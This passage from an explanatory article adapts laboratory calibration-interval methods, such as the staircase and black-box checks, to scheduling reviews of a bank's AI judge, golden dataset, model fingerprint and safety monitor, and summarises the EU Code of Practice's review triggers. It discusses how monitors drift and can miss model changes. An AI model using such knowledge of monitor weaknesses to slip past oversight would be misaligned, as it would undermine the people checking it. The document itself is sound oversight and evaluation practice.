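Laboratories have to decide how often to recalibrate their scales and thermometers, and they rarely know the costs or rates precisely either. *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), published by ILAC and OIML, two international bodies for laboratories and measurement, advises them to start with an informed estimate and adjust it as results come in, rather than keep a fixed interval without review. A 2022 edition has replaced this one, but the 2007 text describes several methods that suit AI references.

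The simplest way to adjust the interval between calibrations is the "staircase" method. Suppose a laboratory allows a scale to be wrong by at most 10 grams. If the scale is within 8 grams (80 per cent of the limit) at its next calibration, the laboratory lengthens the interval. If the scale is wrong by more than 10 grams, the laboratory shortens it. If the error is between 8 and 10 grams, the laboratory keeps the interval the same.

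The bank could use this for its AI judge. Every four weeks, staff mark a sample of new answers and compare their pass rate with the judge's. The bank allows a gap of up to five percentage points. It might wait six weeks before the next comparison if the gap is four points or less, but only two weeks if the gap is more than five.

The sample has to be large enough for this to work. If staff and the judge disagree on a tenth of the answers, the standard error of the gap is about three points with a sample of 100, so chance alone would move the interval up and down. With 1,000 answers, it is one point.

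ILAC and OIML warn against extending the interval too far, because a laboratory that finds a fault may have to withdraw certificates and repeat many jobs. Similarly, if the bank's assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day and the judge fails a check, staff have to doubt every score since the last check it passed. That is 140,000 scores if that check was two weeks ago and 600,000 if it was two months ago.

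A long run of good results is also weak evidence of what will happen after an update, because those results came from the old model. The bank should return to its shortest interval whenever the model or the judge changes.

Laboratories sometimes schedule calibrations by hours of use instead of days, which suits instruments that wear out with use. The bank could reasonably review its golden dataset after every 50,000 conversations, since more conversations bring more new kinds of questions. But ILAC and OIML advise against scheduling by use for instruments that drift even in storage, and a rented model can change while nobody is using it.

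Another of their methods resembles the fingerprint. A small device, the "black box", tests a few critical properties of an instrument every day, and the laboratory fully calibrates the instrument only when the device finds an error. This keeps the instrument in use for as long as possible. ILAC and OIML warn that the instrument may fail in a way the device doesn't measure, and that the device may itself change. Both cautions also apply to AI, so the bank should run its full test from time to time even while the fingerprint matches, and confirm that its fingerprint prompts can still detect a small change.

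### What the EU's code asks of AI developers

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers developers a voluntary way to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which covers models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, requires reviews both after certain events and on a fixed schedule. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers carry out the full risk management process around major decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an existing one. The law firm BCLP says they must also make an assessment at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are doubts about whether their safety framework is adequate or whether they are following it.

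The European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying obligations since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The combination is sensible, but both triggers are too coarse for the bank's references. If a developer didn't consider a safety patch significant, and only a yearly assessment could catch its effect on a monitor, a stale threshold would go unnoticed for six months on average. The rules apply to developers, so a bank that rents a model still needs its own schedule. It should ask in its contract for notice of every change to the model, including those the provider considers minor.

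### A schedule for each kind of reference

The intervals below are starting points for the bank, which should adjust them with the formula and the staircase.

| Reference | What should trigger a review | Routine check | What to do if the check fails | What to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A new policy, tool, model version or group of customers | Compare behaviour every day with the original baseline and the latest approved one | Find the cause, then ask someone outside the engineering team to approve any new baseline | Every past baseline, the data behind it and the reason for each change |
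| Golden dataset | A new model or judge, a changed fee or rule, a suspected leak, or a new kind of request | Run the frozen core every month, re-score the judge's anchor set continuously and have people mark some new answers | Correct outdated answers, recalibrate the judge or replace the rotating questions, and link the old scores to the new | Results for every question, old answers with their dates, and the anchor set's human scores |
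| Fingerprint | An announced update or a change of host, hardware or settings | Compare outputs every hour or every day, depending on the cost of false alarms | Find out what changed and test the model's quality and safety before taking a new fingerprint | The approved version's fingerprint and all the raw responses |
| Monitor | Any change to the model's weights, chat format or standing instructions, however small | Run stored harmless and harmful prompts before each update goes live, and a fresh labelled sample of traffic every month | Reset the threshold if only the error rates moved, or retrain the probe if it ranks requests less well | The labelled prompts, old thresholds, measured error rates and, if possible, the old model |
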